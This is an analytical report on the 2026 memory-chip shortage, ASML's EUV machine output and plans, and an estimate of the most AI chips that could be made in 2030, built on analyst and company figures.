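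In October 2025, SK Hynix announced that customers had already claimed its entire 2026 output of DRAM and NAND, the flash memory used for storage (SK Hynix, 2025). In January 2026, Sadana said that Micron had also sold out for the year and could meet at most two-thirds of some customers' medium-term needs.

As with TSMC's N3 node, the memory makers lacked cleanroom space for more machines. Two of them added space quickly: Micron bought a fab in Taiwan from a maker of older chips, and SK Hynix opened the cleanroom of its M15X fab ahead of schedule. The other new fabs come later, according to SK Hynix (2026), Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026) and a statement by Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, in Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026).

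| Maker | Project | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | M15X | Maximum capacity by the end of 2026 |
| SK Hynix | Yongin, phase 1 | Full-scale operation in 2027 |
| Samsung | P5, Pyeongtaek | Online by 2028 |
| Micron | Hiroshima | First output in 2028 |
| Micron | Cleanrooms funded by its 2027 budget increase | Late 2028 and beyond |

M15X will have gone from its first machines to maximum capacity in little more than a year. This is probably one reason SK Hynix expects its DRAM shipments to grow by about 25 percent in the last quarter of 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *Speicherboom* (2026). The company has about a third of the DRAM market, so that growth would add roughly 8 percent to world shipments. Supply can therefore grow somewhat before 2028, but mostly at SK Hynix, because it already had a building ready.

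Until then, higher demand mainly pushed up prices. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites estimates by the research firm Counterpoint that world DRAM revenue was 369 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4 percent. This implies that the average price per bit rose about 4.5-fold.

### What weaker phone and PC sales release

In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues estimated how much DRAM a fall in sales of phones, PCs and other consumer devices would free up during the year. The last column below converts their estimates into HBM, assuming that makers switch all the released wafers to HBM and that it needs three to four times as much wafer capacity per bit as the DRAM it replaces.

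| Fall in consumer shipments | DRAM released, billion gigabits | Share of 2026 DRAM demand | Possible extra HBM, as a share of 2026 HBM demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 11.1 | About 3% | 8–11% |
| 25 percent | 27.7 | About 7% | 20–27% |
| 50 percent | 55.4 | About 14% | 40–53% |

Chiam and colleagues note that the 25 percent case would release ordinary DRAM equal, in bits, to nearly 80 percent of this year's HBM demand. The same wafers would hold only a quarter to a third as many bits if they were used for HBM.

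The amounts are also small compared with the shortage. In March, Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent company SK Group, said that the industry's wafer supply was more than 20 percent below demand. The comparison is rough, because he profits from high prices and was counting wafers, while Chiam and colleagues count bits. But if both estimates are about right, even halving consumer shipments would close only part of the gap.

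Chiam and colleagues expected a fall of 10 to 15 percent and thought the makers had already allowed for it when they allocated their capacity. The memory this released would then already be counted in supply plans and wouldn't ease the shortage any further. They also expected growing server demand to more than offset the weakness in phones and PCs over the next two years.

Their estimates may be off in either direction. They assume that every percentage point of lost sales frees the same amount of memory, but Patel expects the steepest cuts among cheap phones, which contain less memory, so the lost sales would free less. On the other hand, if halving consumer shipments frees 14 percent of DRAM, consumer devices must use about 28 percent of it, whereas Patel puts their share of memory demand at more than half. He may be including NAND, of which phones and PCs use a larger share. If his figure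 applies to DRAM alone, every amount in the table should be almost twice as large, and halving shipments could close Chey's gap.

In November 2025 the research firm IDC forecast that phone shipments would fall by 0.9 percent in 2026, but by August 2026 it expected a fall of 16.7 percent. These figures come from *Demand destruction is now measurable* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an AI-written compilation, so they deserve some caution. If sales of other consumer devices fell just as much, the combined drop would free up memory equal to a little under 5 percent of DRAM demand by Chiam and colleagues' method. Memory prices kept rising despite the weaker demand for phones.

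Even Samsung's mobile and networks businesses lost 0.6 trillion won in the third quarter because of cost pressures, while its chip division earned 106.5 trillion won, according to *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns* (Mathur, 2026).

### When ordinary DRAM paid better than HBM

HBM used to earn higher margins than ordinary DRAM, which gave makers a reason to move wafers to it. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues wrote that this reason had disappeared, because margins on ordinary DRAM had caught up with or passed those on HBM.

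Suppose HBM sells for five times as much per bit as ordinary DRAM but takes three times the wafer capacity. A wafer of HBM then brings in 1.7 times as much revenue as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. If the price of ordinary DRAM doubles while the HBM price stays the same, the HBM wafer brings in only 0.8 times as much and still costs more to make. Something like this happened in early 2026. Makers had already largely agreed HBM prices for the year, while TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by 90 to 95 percent in the first quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse* (2026).

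Bateman (2026), an analyst at the research firm Omdia, disagrees and puts gross margins on HBM at 60 to 70 percent, much higher than on standard DRAM. Later results make it hard to believe that HBM had the higher margin for most of 2026. Micron's gross margin across all its products reached 87 percent in the quarter that ended in early September, so if HBM earned 60 to 70 percent, the rest of its memory must have earned more than 87 percent on average. 鲍 (2026) reports in *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%* that Mehrotra told analysts much higher HBM prices for 2027 had narrowed the margin gap with ordinary DRAM, which suggests that HBM margins were still lower.

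After the reversal, the companies kept making HBM to fulfil their contracts, and SK Hynix is using M15X to make more HBM4. But makers could still assign some wafers to either product, so AI chip designers who wanted more HBM than they had ordered now had to outbid buyers of ordinary memory.

Higher HBM prices can restore memory makers' incentive to switch production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, but switching then weakens that incentive. Each additional bit of HBM means three or four fewer bits of ordinary DRAM, so ordinary DRAM gets scarcer and its price rises again. As long as the makers have no spare wafers, AI companies can secure more HBM only by making other memory more expensive, including the memory in their own servers.

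### How long the shortage could last

SK Hynix has made the longest-range forecasts. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in July 2026 that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history and that demand would exceed the company's capacity "even beyond 2030", according to CNA's *SK Hynix CEO sees worst-ever memory supply shortage in 2027* (2026). In August he said he expected the shortage to last until the end of 2030 but that nobody could know exactly, as 赵 reports in *海力士CEO：存储短缺将持续到2030年底，之后需求也无需担心*.

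Micron expects memory supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and does not foresee a point when it catches up with demand. Samsung was more cautious in October, when it forecast a tight market through 2028 and attributed that view to market research firms. Chen Ching-wen, who runs the Taiwanese memory-module maker TeamGroup, thinks supply and demand could balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest, according to Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar* (2026).

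All of these companies sell memory, and they benefit when customers fear a long shortage, because those customers sign longer contracts at higher prices. Through 2028, however, their forecasts depend largely on construction times. Samsung said that even a large increase in the industry's investment in 2027 would hardly increase the number of bits the industry produces in 2028. The forecasts for 2029 and 2030 are less reliable because fabs that companies start building now can be running by then, and nobody knows how much memory AI companies will want.

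Earlier memory booms ended in oversupply. High prices lead every maker to build at the same time, and the new fabs open two or three years later, whether or not demand has held up. By then the makers have paid for the buildings and machines, so they keep producing as long as the price covers their running costs. The boom of 2017 and 2018 was followed by a slump in 2019, and the pandemic boom ended in losses for the makers in 2023.

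Kwak expects the next downturn to be milder because customers increasingly order memory designed for their own needs, which ties supply more closely to demand. That may be true for HBM, but the argument is less convincing for ordinary DRAM, which still makes up about nine-tenths of the bits and is largely interchangeable between buyers.

Long-term contracts are a better reason to expect a milder downturn. Micron has signed 26 agreements that oblige customers to pay even if they don't take the memory, some running to 2031. The agreements account for about $150 billion in future sales, and customers have backed them with $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits. SK Hynix has contracts with 14 large customers for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. It also claims to be "effectively sold out" through 2029 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, 2026), but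 this is weaker evidence because it includes volumes still under negotiation. SK Hynix's contract prices can also move with the market within an agreed range, so the contracts protect its sales volume better than its profits.

Many of the contracts depend on the same few AI companies and cloud providers. If those companies cut spending together, several large buyers could try to renegotiate at once. Investors have been worrying about this. By 28 October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, even though the company had just reported record profits (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

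Memory makers are investing more but remain careful. Samsung's chip division is spending 76.8 trillion won in 2026, 62 percent more than in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026). SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won, up from about 30 trillion, and significantly more in 2027. Yet it is also returning about 100 trillion won to shareholders, much of it from one-off gains on its stake in the memory maker Kioxia. Bateman accuses the industry of engineering the scarcity. A lack of cleanroom space is enough to explain the shortage in 2026, but SK Hynix could clearly afford to prepare more space for 2029 than it has committed to.

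South Korea's government plans with Samsung and SK Hynix to double the country's memory capacity within five years, according to TechCentral's *More bad news for memory prices* (2026). That is growth of about 15 percent a year, and more of the new output would arrive around 2030 than before 2028.

Memory prices were still rising in autumn 2026, but more slowly. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to Sözcü. SK Hynix's average DRAM price rose by a percentage in the high 20s in the third quarter, and the brokerage Eugene Investment & Securities expects a further rise of 17 percent in the first quarter of 2027.

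If AI spending falls around 2029, when many of the new fabs are running, memory could become cheap again. That would help AI developers at first, because they could equip more accelerators for the same money. But memory makers would probably stop building, as they did in 2023, and when demand next surged, buyers would again have to wait two years or more for new fabs.

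## ASML and the supply of EUV machines

New fabs for memory and N3 wafers need EUV machines, which only ASML makes. The company expects to ship about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It plans to make about 85 in 2027 and is looking for ways to make 110 or more in 2028, but in October 2026 it said this still wouldn't satisfy its customers. Patel estimates that printing a gigawatt's worth of AI chips takes about three and a half machines a full year.

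### How an EUV machine works

The light comes from droplets of molten tin. As Patel describes it, a laser hits each droplet three times. The first pulse expands the droplet, the second gives it the right shape, and the third makes the tin emit light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres by delivering enough energy. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, makes this light source.

Glass and even air absorb light of this wavelength, so the machine works in a vacuum and guides the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has a precisely curved surface coated with many extremely thin layers, and a flaw in either spoils the pattern. Patel counts about 18 mirrors per machine and says the German optics company Carl Zeiss supplies the most important ones. At 65 machines a year, that comes to about 1,200 mirrors. Patel calls the work artisanal, because the numbers are too small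 for mass production.

The light reflects off the mask on its way to the wafer. Platforms called stages carry the mask and the wafer in opposite directions while the light sweeps across each small rectangle of the wafer. Patel puts the acceleration at about nine times that of gravity. The chip's layers have to align to within 3 nanometres, and errors in several parts add up, so most of the parts have to move with an error of less than 1 nanometre.

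ASML rates its current model, the NXE:3800E, at 230 wafers an hour, but Patel assumes only about 75 in his estimates for AI chips. Part of the difference is probably that ASML's rating assumes a fixed dose of light per wafer, while fabs often use more for fine patterns, which slows the machine. The ratings are therefore more useful for comparing machines than for predicting a fab's output.

### What slows production

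In 2022, ASML relied on more than 700 suppliers, about 200 of them difficult or impossible to replace, according to Svět hardware's Czech summary of a *Financial Times* interview with Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive. A complex lens can take a year to make. Some suppliers would need several years to expand, because they have to add factory space and then hire and train workers. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on EUV optics and says their skills take a long time to learn.

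ASML assembles and tests each machine in a cleanroom in the Netherlands, then flies it to the customer in pieces on several planes. Reassembling and testing it at the customer's factory takes many months, so a machine shipped in the autumn may not print chips for sale until the following year. ASML also has to hire more installation staff as it ships more machines.

ASML is trying to shorten its cycle time. *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026) defines this as the period between starting production in ASML's cleanrooms and shipping the machine. A shorter cycle lets ASML make more machines in the same space. If the number of machines being assembled at once stays the same, going from 65 to 85 machines a year requires a cycle about 24 percent shorter, and going from 65 to 110 requires one about 41 percent shorter. The cuts can be smaller if ASML finds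 room to assemble more machines at once.

Chipmaking equipment typically arrives 18 months to two years after it is ordered, according to The Korea Times' *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026). Much of the equipment that chipmakers received in late 2026 was therefore ordered in about 2025, when ASML itself was still cautious about 2026.

### ASML's plans since 2022

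Capacity, shipments and orders are easy to confuse in ASML's announcements. Capacity is how many machines ASML could make in a year. Shipments are the machines that leave its factory, and orders are customers' commitments to buy machines for later delivery. The plan ASML announced in 2022 was for capacity.

The pandemic had left chipmakers desperate for machines, and in 2022 ASML could deliver only 60 percent of the DUV machines that customers wanted, according to Svět hardware's *ASML dokáže letos splnit jen 60 procent objednávek na DUV*. ASML had planned a capacity of 70 standard EUV machines a year by 2025, but raised that goal to 90 seven months after announcing it. Wennink said the older plan relied on market information that was about a year old, Bits&Chips reported. In November 2022 ASML announced a planned capacity of 90 EUV and 600 DUV machines a year for 2025 to 2026, according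 to Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand*.

Actual shipments in 2025 were only about half of 90. RTÉ's *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI demand boosts new orders* (2026) describes 60 machines as 25 percent more than in 2025, which implies 48. In October 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, called 65 machines an increase of more than 50 percent, which implies 43 or fewer. The figure of 48 may include some High NA machines, ASML's newest, which the company counts separately.

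ASML didn't reach the planned capacity either. It put its 2026 capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65. In *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*, van Gerven (2026) writes that ASML could activate its post-pandemic expansion when needed. The company had prepared to make more machines, but it still had to add staff and parts first. DUV output is even further below the plan. ASML sold 153 new lithography machines of all kinds in the first half of 2026, less than half the pace in the 2022 plan.

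In October 2025, ASML (2025) expected only that its 2026 sales would not fall below their 2025 level. It thought AI investment would have only a partial effect in 2026 and that sales to China would drop significantly. The table shows how quickly this outlook changed. "Low NA" is ASML's name for its standard EUV machines.

| Date of outlook | Sales expected in 2026 | Low NA machines, 2026 | Low NA machines, 2027 | Low NA machines, 2028 |
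|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | No lower than in 2025 (€32.7 billion) | | | |
| January 2026 | €34–39 billion | | | |
| April 2026 | €36–40 billion | At least 60 | At least 80 | |
| July 2026 | €43–45 billion | About 65 | About 85 | About 110, under study |
| October 2026 | €44–45 billion | About 65 | About 85 | More than 110, under study |

ASML had also forecast annual sales of €44 billion to €60 billion for 2030, and repeated that forecast in October 2025. A year later it expected to reach the bottom of that range in 2026, four years early. Sales depend on prices and upgrades as well as on the number of machines, but demand clearly grew much faster than ASML had foreseen.

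ASML (2026) said in April that its production of immersion machines, the most advanced DUV type, had started the year slowly because in 2025 it had expected much lower demand for them. It has since sped up production and expects to ship about 130 in 2026, the same as in 2025.

At ASML's annual meeting that month, Fouquet told shareholders that the company would avoid becoming the chip industry's bottleneck "by all possible means", van Gerven reports. ASML did not want a repeat of the pandemic boom, when its capacity covered only about half of demand.

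In July, ASML (2026) said it planned to raise EUV capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and was "investigating" another 30 percent for 2028. It gave the same percentages for immersion machines. Chief financial officer Roger Dassen told analysts that 85 machines was the balance between what customers wanted and what ASML and its suppliers could make, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Fouquet added that demand for 2027 was still changing. By 14 October, demand had outgrown the plan, and Fouquet said that two increases of 30 percent would not be enough to meet it.

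ASML's forecasts have been both too high and too low. In 2022 it prepared for about twice as many EUV machines as it shipped in 2025, and it expected little or no growth a few months before the AI boom filled its order book. The October warning is good evidence of current demand but weaker evidence of demand in 2029.

### How firm the figure for 2028 is

News reports often present the 2028 increase as more certain than ASML did. In October, for instance, Sterling and Vifflin (2026) wrote that ASML had said in July it would raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and again in 2028, but Fouquet still called the 2028 increase an "aspiration" that month. Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reports that ASML is now looking at adding perhaps a dozen machines to the 110, for a total of about 122. Forecasters can treat the 85 machines in 2027 as planned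 output, most of which ASML has already sold, but 110 and 122 are possibilities it is still working on.

By July, orders for 2027 covered nearly all of that year's EUV capacity. ASML had many orders for 2028, but fewer than 110, and Dassen said the company was preparing the increase because of customers' forecasts. In September, Sterling reported that analysts at the bank JPMorgan had met Dassen and written in a note that most new orders were for delivery in 2028.

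Some customers also want to order for 2029 and 2030, but ASML isn't accepting those orders yet. Dassen said ASML didn't want to sell out to the quickest buyers and then turn away later ones. ASML also wants to check whether its customers' fabs will be ready for the machines. Its order book therefore can't show demand after 2028. Customers haven't had to put down any money so far for 2029 and 2030, whereas orders for earlier years now require large down payments, which Dassen called "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels.

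### Faster machines and upgrades

ASML can also help chipmakers print more wafers by making each machine faster. The average new machine will be faster in 2027 because ASML will ship hardly any of its older D model. Dassen estimated that 30 percent more machines will provide about 45 percent more wafer capacity, which implies that the average new machine will be about 12 percent faster than the average one shipped in 2026. The 45 percent compares the capacity of machines shipped in 2027 with that of machines shipped in 2026, so total capacity will grow by much less.

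Upgrading the EUV machines already in fabs is the quickest way to increase output, because customers don't have to build a new cleanroom or wait for delivery. ASML (2026) said that many upgrades consist mainly of software and take up little machine time. If an upgrade made all of the roughly 250 to 300 installed machines 5 percent faster, the gain would equal the output of 13 to 15 more machines, about as many as the extra dozen that ASML is considering for 2028. An upgrade may suit only the newer models, which would make the gain smaller.

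Chipmakers are buying upgrades quickly. ASML's sales of services and upgrades reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, €400 million above its forecast, mostly because of upgrades. In July it expected these sales to grow by over 30 percent in 2026, and by October it expected about 50 percent.

| Machine or change | Rated wafers an hour | When |
|---|---|---|
| NXE:3800E, as first rated | 220 | Before 2026 |
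| NXE:3800E, current rating | 230 | 2026 |
| NXE:3800F | 260 | Small numbers in 2027, more from 2028 |
| Low NA with a 1,000-watt light source | 330 | 2031 |

The increase from 230 to 330 wafers an hour would raise output per machine by 43 percent. A stronger source delivers the necessary light in less time, so the wafer can move faster. ASML demonstrated the 1,000-watt source in early 2026, with about double the power that Patel gives for existing sources. But ASML doesn't expect machines to reach 330 wafers an hour until 2031, which will be too late for the shortage in 2027 and 2028.

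Printing more wafers also means measuring more of them, because fabs check how well the layers line up. Fouquet said in ASML's October results video that measurement could also become a limit if the measuring machines didn't get faster. ASML's newest measuring machine, the YieldStar 550, is 60 percent more productive than its predecessor.

### The new campus and High NA machines

Fouquet said in July that ASML could make 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028 by using its existing space better, without new cleanrooms. For growth after that, ASML is building a second campus near Eindhoven. It first expected to open the site around or after 2030, then suggested in May 2025 that the first employees could move in by 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML accelerates 50-football-fields-size mega expansion plans in the Netherlands*. ASML then still faced an overloaded power grid, limits on nitrogen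 emissions and negotiations over land. It broke ground in September 2026 and plans to complete the first phase in 2029.

The campus will include what ASML calls a Flow Factory, laid out to speed up assembly, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext. But ASML will have to hire and train the staff, and customers will need months to install each machine, so the campus will add few, if any, working machines before 2030.

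High NA machines are another slow remedy. NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of the range of angles from which the optics can collect light. A higher value allows finer detail. Standard EUV machines have an NA of 0.33 and can print features of about 13 nanometres in one exposure, while High NA machines have an NA of 0.55 and can print features of 8 nanometres (Shilov, 2024, *ASML to Ship Multiple High-NA Tools in 2025, Expands Production Capacities*). Standard machines can also print the smaller features, but only by splitting the pattern over several exposures, which costs more and can lower the yield.

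Chipmakers reported in 2026 that, for some layers, High NA could replace three masks with one and cut about 100 process steps to 10. One High NA exposure would then free three exposures on standard machines. High NA therefore eases the shortage only where a chip needs very fine patterns, and only after the chipmaker has adapted its process to it.

Price is the main obstacle to adopting High NA machines. One cost €350 million in 2024, about twice as much as a standard EUV machine. ASML's executives argued that year that the simpler process would justify the price by 2026 or 2027, while several industry analysts expected wide adoption only around 2030. Intel is close to ASML's schedule. By July 2026 it was using High NA for some of its newest PC processors, and by September it had processed more than a million wafers with it, according to Jacob. Samsung plans to start mass production with High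 NA in 2028, and TSMC plans to do so around 2030, in line with the analysts' forecast.

In 2022 ASML planned to be able to make 20 High NA machines a year by 2027 to 2028. In July 2026 Dassen put the number shipped in the low single digits, according to Reuters' *ASML financial guidance includes Terafab plans, CFO says*. Nearly all the growth in EUV supply before 2029 will therefore have to come from standard machines.

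### Whether suppliers or assembly limit output

In March 2026 Patel argued that ASML couldn't increase production quickly because its suppliers, above all Zeiss and Cymer, hadn't tried to expand much. He thought these suppliers considered an increase from about 60 machines a year to 100 ambitious, but that AI companies would need a couple of hundred. He forecast 70 machines in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030.

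ASML gives a different reason. In October, Fouquet said that ASML's suppliers, including Zeiss, were not the limiting factor, Khaleej Times reports. JPMorgan analysts named the speed of EUV assembly as the limit in a September note, but they had just spoken to ASML's finance chief, so the note doesn't independently confirm Fouquet's claim.

Still, ASML knows its own factory better than outsiders do, and its plans fit its explanation. If Zeiss couldn't deliver mirrors for more than 85 or 110 machines, shortening the assembly time wouldn't help, and ASML would have little reason to prioritize it. ASML's July plan would also take it past 100 machines two years earlier than Patel expected.

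Patel may still be right about larger increases. He was talking about 200 or more machines a year, while ASML was talking about roughly 85 to 122. At that higher volume, Zeiss would have to make over 3,600 mirrors a year, about three times as many as in 2026, with staff who take years to train. Once ASML speeds up assembly, the supply of optics could become the main limit on production. Because a complex lens can take a year to make, suppliers need to know well in advance how many machines ASML wants to build in 2028. A late decision could leave ASML short of parts even if its suppliers have kept up until now.

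It is unclear whether ASML already limits chip production. Han Dieperink, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Aureus, told Khaleej Times that ASML "is now the bottleneck". But an industry official quoted by The Korea Times said machines ordered now were unlikely to face serious delays, although that could change if demand stays strong. In 2026 chipmakers were mainly short of cleanroom space.

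EUV machines could become scarcer as new fabs open. TSMC plans to start production at new N3 fabs in 2027 and 2028, when SK Hynix and Samsung will also be equipping new memory fabs. All three will need EUV machines at about the same time, and Terafab may need some too. If ASML can't supply enough, some cleanrooms will stand partly empty. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, accepted that risk in 2022, saying that a shortage of machines wouldn't stop construction because they could be installed after the buildings were finished.

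ASML has also used the shortage to raise prices. Dassen said in October that the company had finished price talks with its main customers and that the increases would take effect partly in 2027 and fully from 2028. Higher prices give ASML more money to expand, but they can't speed up assembly in the next few months.

### Doubts about demand in 2028 and 2029

Investors are less confident than ASML's customers. In June 2026 its shares traded at more than 45 times expected yearly earnings, but by October they traded at about 30 times, even though analysts had raised their profit forecasts. Janardan Menon, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, said the fall was mainly due to scepticism about very high expectations for 2028 and 2029. He told Khaleej Times that AI companies might struggle to finance their data centres or find enough power for them, and that ASML's price-to-earnings ratio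 could drop to the low 20s in a downturn.

Mark Sloan, an analyst at the wealth manager Stonehage Fleming, expects supply to remain a bigger problem for ASML than demand. His firm's fund had 3.5 percent of its money in ASML shares, so he has an interest in that view. The fall in share prices shows that many investors don't fully trust the 2028 forecasts. It doesn't prove that orders will weaken, because share prices also reflect interest rates and investors' moods.

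ASML has limited its risk. The increases for 2027 and 2028 use existing buildings, customers pay deposits, and the company can hire more slowly if orders drop. The new campus is riskier, because ASML has to pay for it years before it knows how many machines customers will want in 2029. If demand falls by then, ASML could have the capacity to make far more machines than it ships, as it did after the pandemic boom.

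## An estimate of the most AI chips that could be made in 2030

The number of EUV machines in the world's fabs limits how many advanced chips those fabs can make. In March 2026 Patel used this limit to estimate that the world could make at most 200 gigawatts' worth of AI chips in 2030, ten times the data-centre capacity he expected the United States to add in 2026. For simplicity, he assumed that every machine would print only AI chips. The estimate falls to roughly 95 to 145 gigawatts if we use ASML's latest plans, count only machines shipped before 2030, and leave a quarter to half of their time for other products.

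### From wafers to machines

Patel starts with the wafers needed for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, counts the EUV passes those wafers require, and divides by the number of passes one machine can make in a year.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EUV passes on 3-nanometre wafers | 55,000 wafers × 20 passes | 1.1 million |
| EUV passes on 6,000 5-nanometre and 170,000 DRAM wafers | The rest of Patel's total | About 0.9 million |
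| EUV passes per gigawatt | 1.1 million + 0.9 million | About 2 million |
| Passes per machine in a year | 75 wafers an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% | About 591,000 |
| Machines per gigawatt | 2 million ÷ 591,000 | 3.4 (Patel says 3.5) |
| Machines in 2030 | 250 to 300 already installed, plus shipments from 2026 to 2030 | About 700 |
| Maximum output in 2030 | 700 ÷ 3.5 | 200 gigawatts a year |

The same 3.4 machines can print another gigawatt of chips the following year, so the 200 gigawatts are what could be made each year. Without Patel's rounding, 700 machines could print 207 gigawatts a year, and the comparisons below use that figure.

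Patel doesn't say how many EUV passes a DRAM wafer takes, but we can estimate it from his total. If each 5-nanometre wafer takes 10 to 20 passes, all 6,000 take 60,000 to 120,000, which leaves nearly five for each DRAM wafer. Memory would then account for about 40 percent of the EUV passes needed for a gigawatt.

### How fast the machines work

ASML rates its current EUV machine at 230 wafers an hour, about three times Patel's figure of 75. At 230, a machine would make 1.8 million passes a year, a gigawatt of AI chips would need 1.1 machines, and the limit for 2030 would be 635 gigawatts. No other input changes the result as much, and Patel doesn't explain where his figure comes from.

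Each wafer takes about 16 seconds at 230 wafers an hour and 48 seconds at 75. Fabs often use extra light, which lengthens each exposure. But the machine spends part of the 16 seconds moving the wafer, which takes the same time however much light is used, so light alone could explain the gap only if fabs used more than three times as much as ASML assumes. Slower old machines, test wafers and waiting for other equipment probably account for some of the gap.

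Past production gives a rough check. Epoch AI estimated that the world made 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers at 3 to 5 nanometres in the year to August 2025. Even at 20 passes each, those wafers needed at most 70 million passes. The table compares this with the number of passes 250 to 300 machines could make.

| Wafers an hour | Passes all machines could make in a year | Left for memory, other nodes and development |
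|---|---|---|
| 75 | 148–177 million | About 80–110 million |
| 230 | 453–544 million | About 380–480 million |

If machines averaged 230 wafers an hour, memory and the other uses would have to take up at least five times as many passes as all 3- to 5-nanometre chips. Otherwise, chipmakers would be leaving most machines idle while queuing for new ones. Somewhat fewer machines were running that year than Patel counts for early 2026, but the difference is too small to make 230 plausible. The true average is probably much closer to 75 than to 230, although it could well be 100, which would raise the limit to 276 gigawatts.

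Patel uses the same speed for every machine, but he also says ASML has more than doubled the capabilities of its EUV machines since the early models, especially their speed and alignment. If 75 wafers an hour is right for a new machine and the oldest 275 work half as fast, the limit falls to 166 gigawatts. If 75 is the average for machines already installed and new ones are 50 percent faster, the limit rises to 270 gigawatts.

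### How many passes a gigawatt needs

If a 3-nanometre wafer needed 15 passes instead of 20, the limit would rise to 240 gigawatts, and if it needed 25, the limit would fall to 182. The number of passes is more likely to rise than fall. In April 2026 ASML said that makers of both logic and DRAM were using more EUV. If DRAM wafers went from nearly five passes to eight, the limit would fall to about 162 gigawatts.

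High NA machines could work in the opposite direction by replacing several standard passes with one. Patel's 700 machines don't include them. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel can print certain layers of its 18A process on either type of machine with matching yields. Each layer Intel moves to High NA frees time on its standard machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), TSMC won't adopt High NA until about 2030, but Samsung plans to use it for DRAM from 2028. Memory could therefore benefit sooner than AI processors.

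A new kind of memory, 3D DRAM, could save more EUV passes. Ordinary DRAM has a single layer of memory cells on each die, while 3D DRAM would have many, so chipmakers would get far more bits from each pass. Halving the EUV work for memory would raise the limit to about 260 gigawatts. Patel thinks 3D DRAM is very likely to succeed, but he expects it at the end of this decade or early in the next. Memory makers would also have to replace many of the machines in their fabs, so it can't contribute much by 2030.

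The number of wafers needed per gigawatt of chips will also change. Patel's figures are for Rubin, a 2026 design, and by 2030 most new AI chips will be later models. If these draw less power for the same area of silicon, each gigawatt will require more wafers. The limit in gigawatts will then fall, even though each gigawatt will provide more computing.

### AI's share of the machines

Going by Patel's figures, AI seems far from using every EUV machine. Printing the chips for the 20 gigawatts that he expects the United States to add in 2026 would occupy about 68 machines, roughly a quarter of those installed. The share could be lower, because many of the chips are 5-nanometre Blackwells, which probably need fewer EUV passes, or higher, because other countries are building data centres too.

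Growth from 20 gigawatts to 207 therefore comes from having about 2.5 times as many machines and using about four times as large a share of their time for AI. That larger share would come from other products, leaving no EUV capacity for new phones, PCs or ordinary servers.

The table shows how each change affects the limit if Patel's other inputs stay the same.

| Changed input | Maximum output in 2030, gigawatts a year |
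|---|---|
| None | 207 |
| 230 wafers an hour | 635 |
| 100 wafers an hour | 276 |
| Oldest 275 machines at half speed | 166 |
| 15 EUV passes per 3-nanometre wafer | 240 |
| 25 EUV passes per 3-nanometre wafer | 182 |
| Eight EUV passes per DRAM wafer | 162 |
| AI uses 75 percent of machine time | 155 |
| AI uses 50 percent of machine time | 103 |

### How many machines there will be

ASML now plans to grow faster than Patel expected, from about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 to 85 in 2027 and possibly 110 in 2028. It has given no numbers for 2029 or 2030, but Fouquet said in October that the company was looking for ways to expand "especially in 2028 and beyond" (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026).

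The table starts from 275 machines, the middle of Patel's range. The main case assumes ASML reaches 110 machines in 2028 and stays there. Patel gave no figures for 2028 and 2029, so the first row fills them in with a steady rise.

| Case | Machines shipped in 2028, 2029, 2030 | Limit with machines shipped by end of 2029 | Limit with machines shipped by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's forecast | 87, 93, 100 | 179 GW | 208 GW |
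| No increase after 2027 | 85, 85, 85 | 176 GW | 201 GW |
| Main case | 110, 110, 110 | 191 GW | 223 GW |
| Growth of 30 percent a year continues | 110, 143, 186 | 200 GW | 255 GW |
| Jump to 200 machines in 2029 | 110, 200, 200 | 217 GW | 276 GW |

Patel counts machines shipped by the end of 2030. The end of 2029 is a better cut-off for chips that ship in 2030, because installing a machine takes months, and processing and packaging the chips takes several more.

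ASML's new plans raise the limit by only about 7 percent compared with Patel's forecast. Even if ASML shipped 200 machines a year in 2029 and 2030 instead of 110, an increase of 82 percent, the 2030 limit would rise by 14 percent, from 191 to 217 gigawatts. Chipmakers will already have about 535 machines by the end of 2028 in this case, so one year's extra shipments add little to the total. Each later year at 200 machines instead of 110 would add another 27 gigawatts to yearly output.

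An error of 25 machines in the starting number would shift the limit by about 7 gigawatts. Patel also assumes that chipmakers retire no machines, although the oldest ones in volume production will be about ten years old by 2030. The current shortage makes early retirement unlikely.

### Fabs, memory and money

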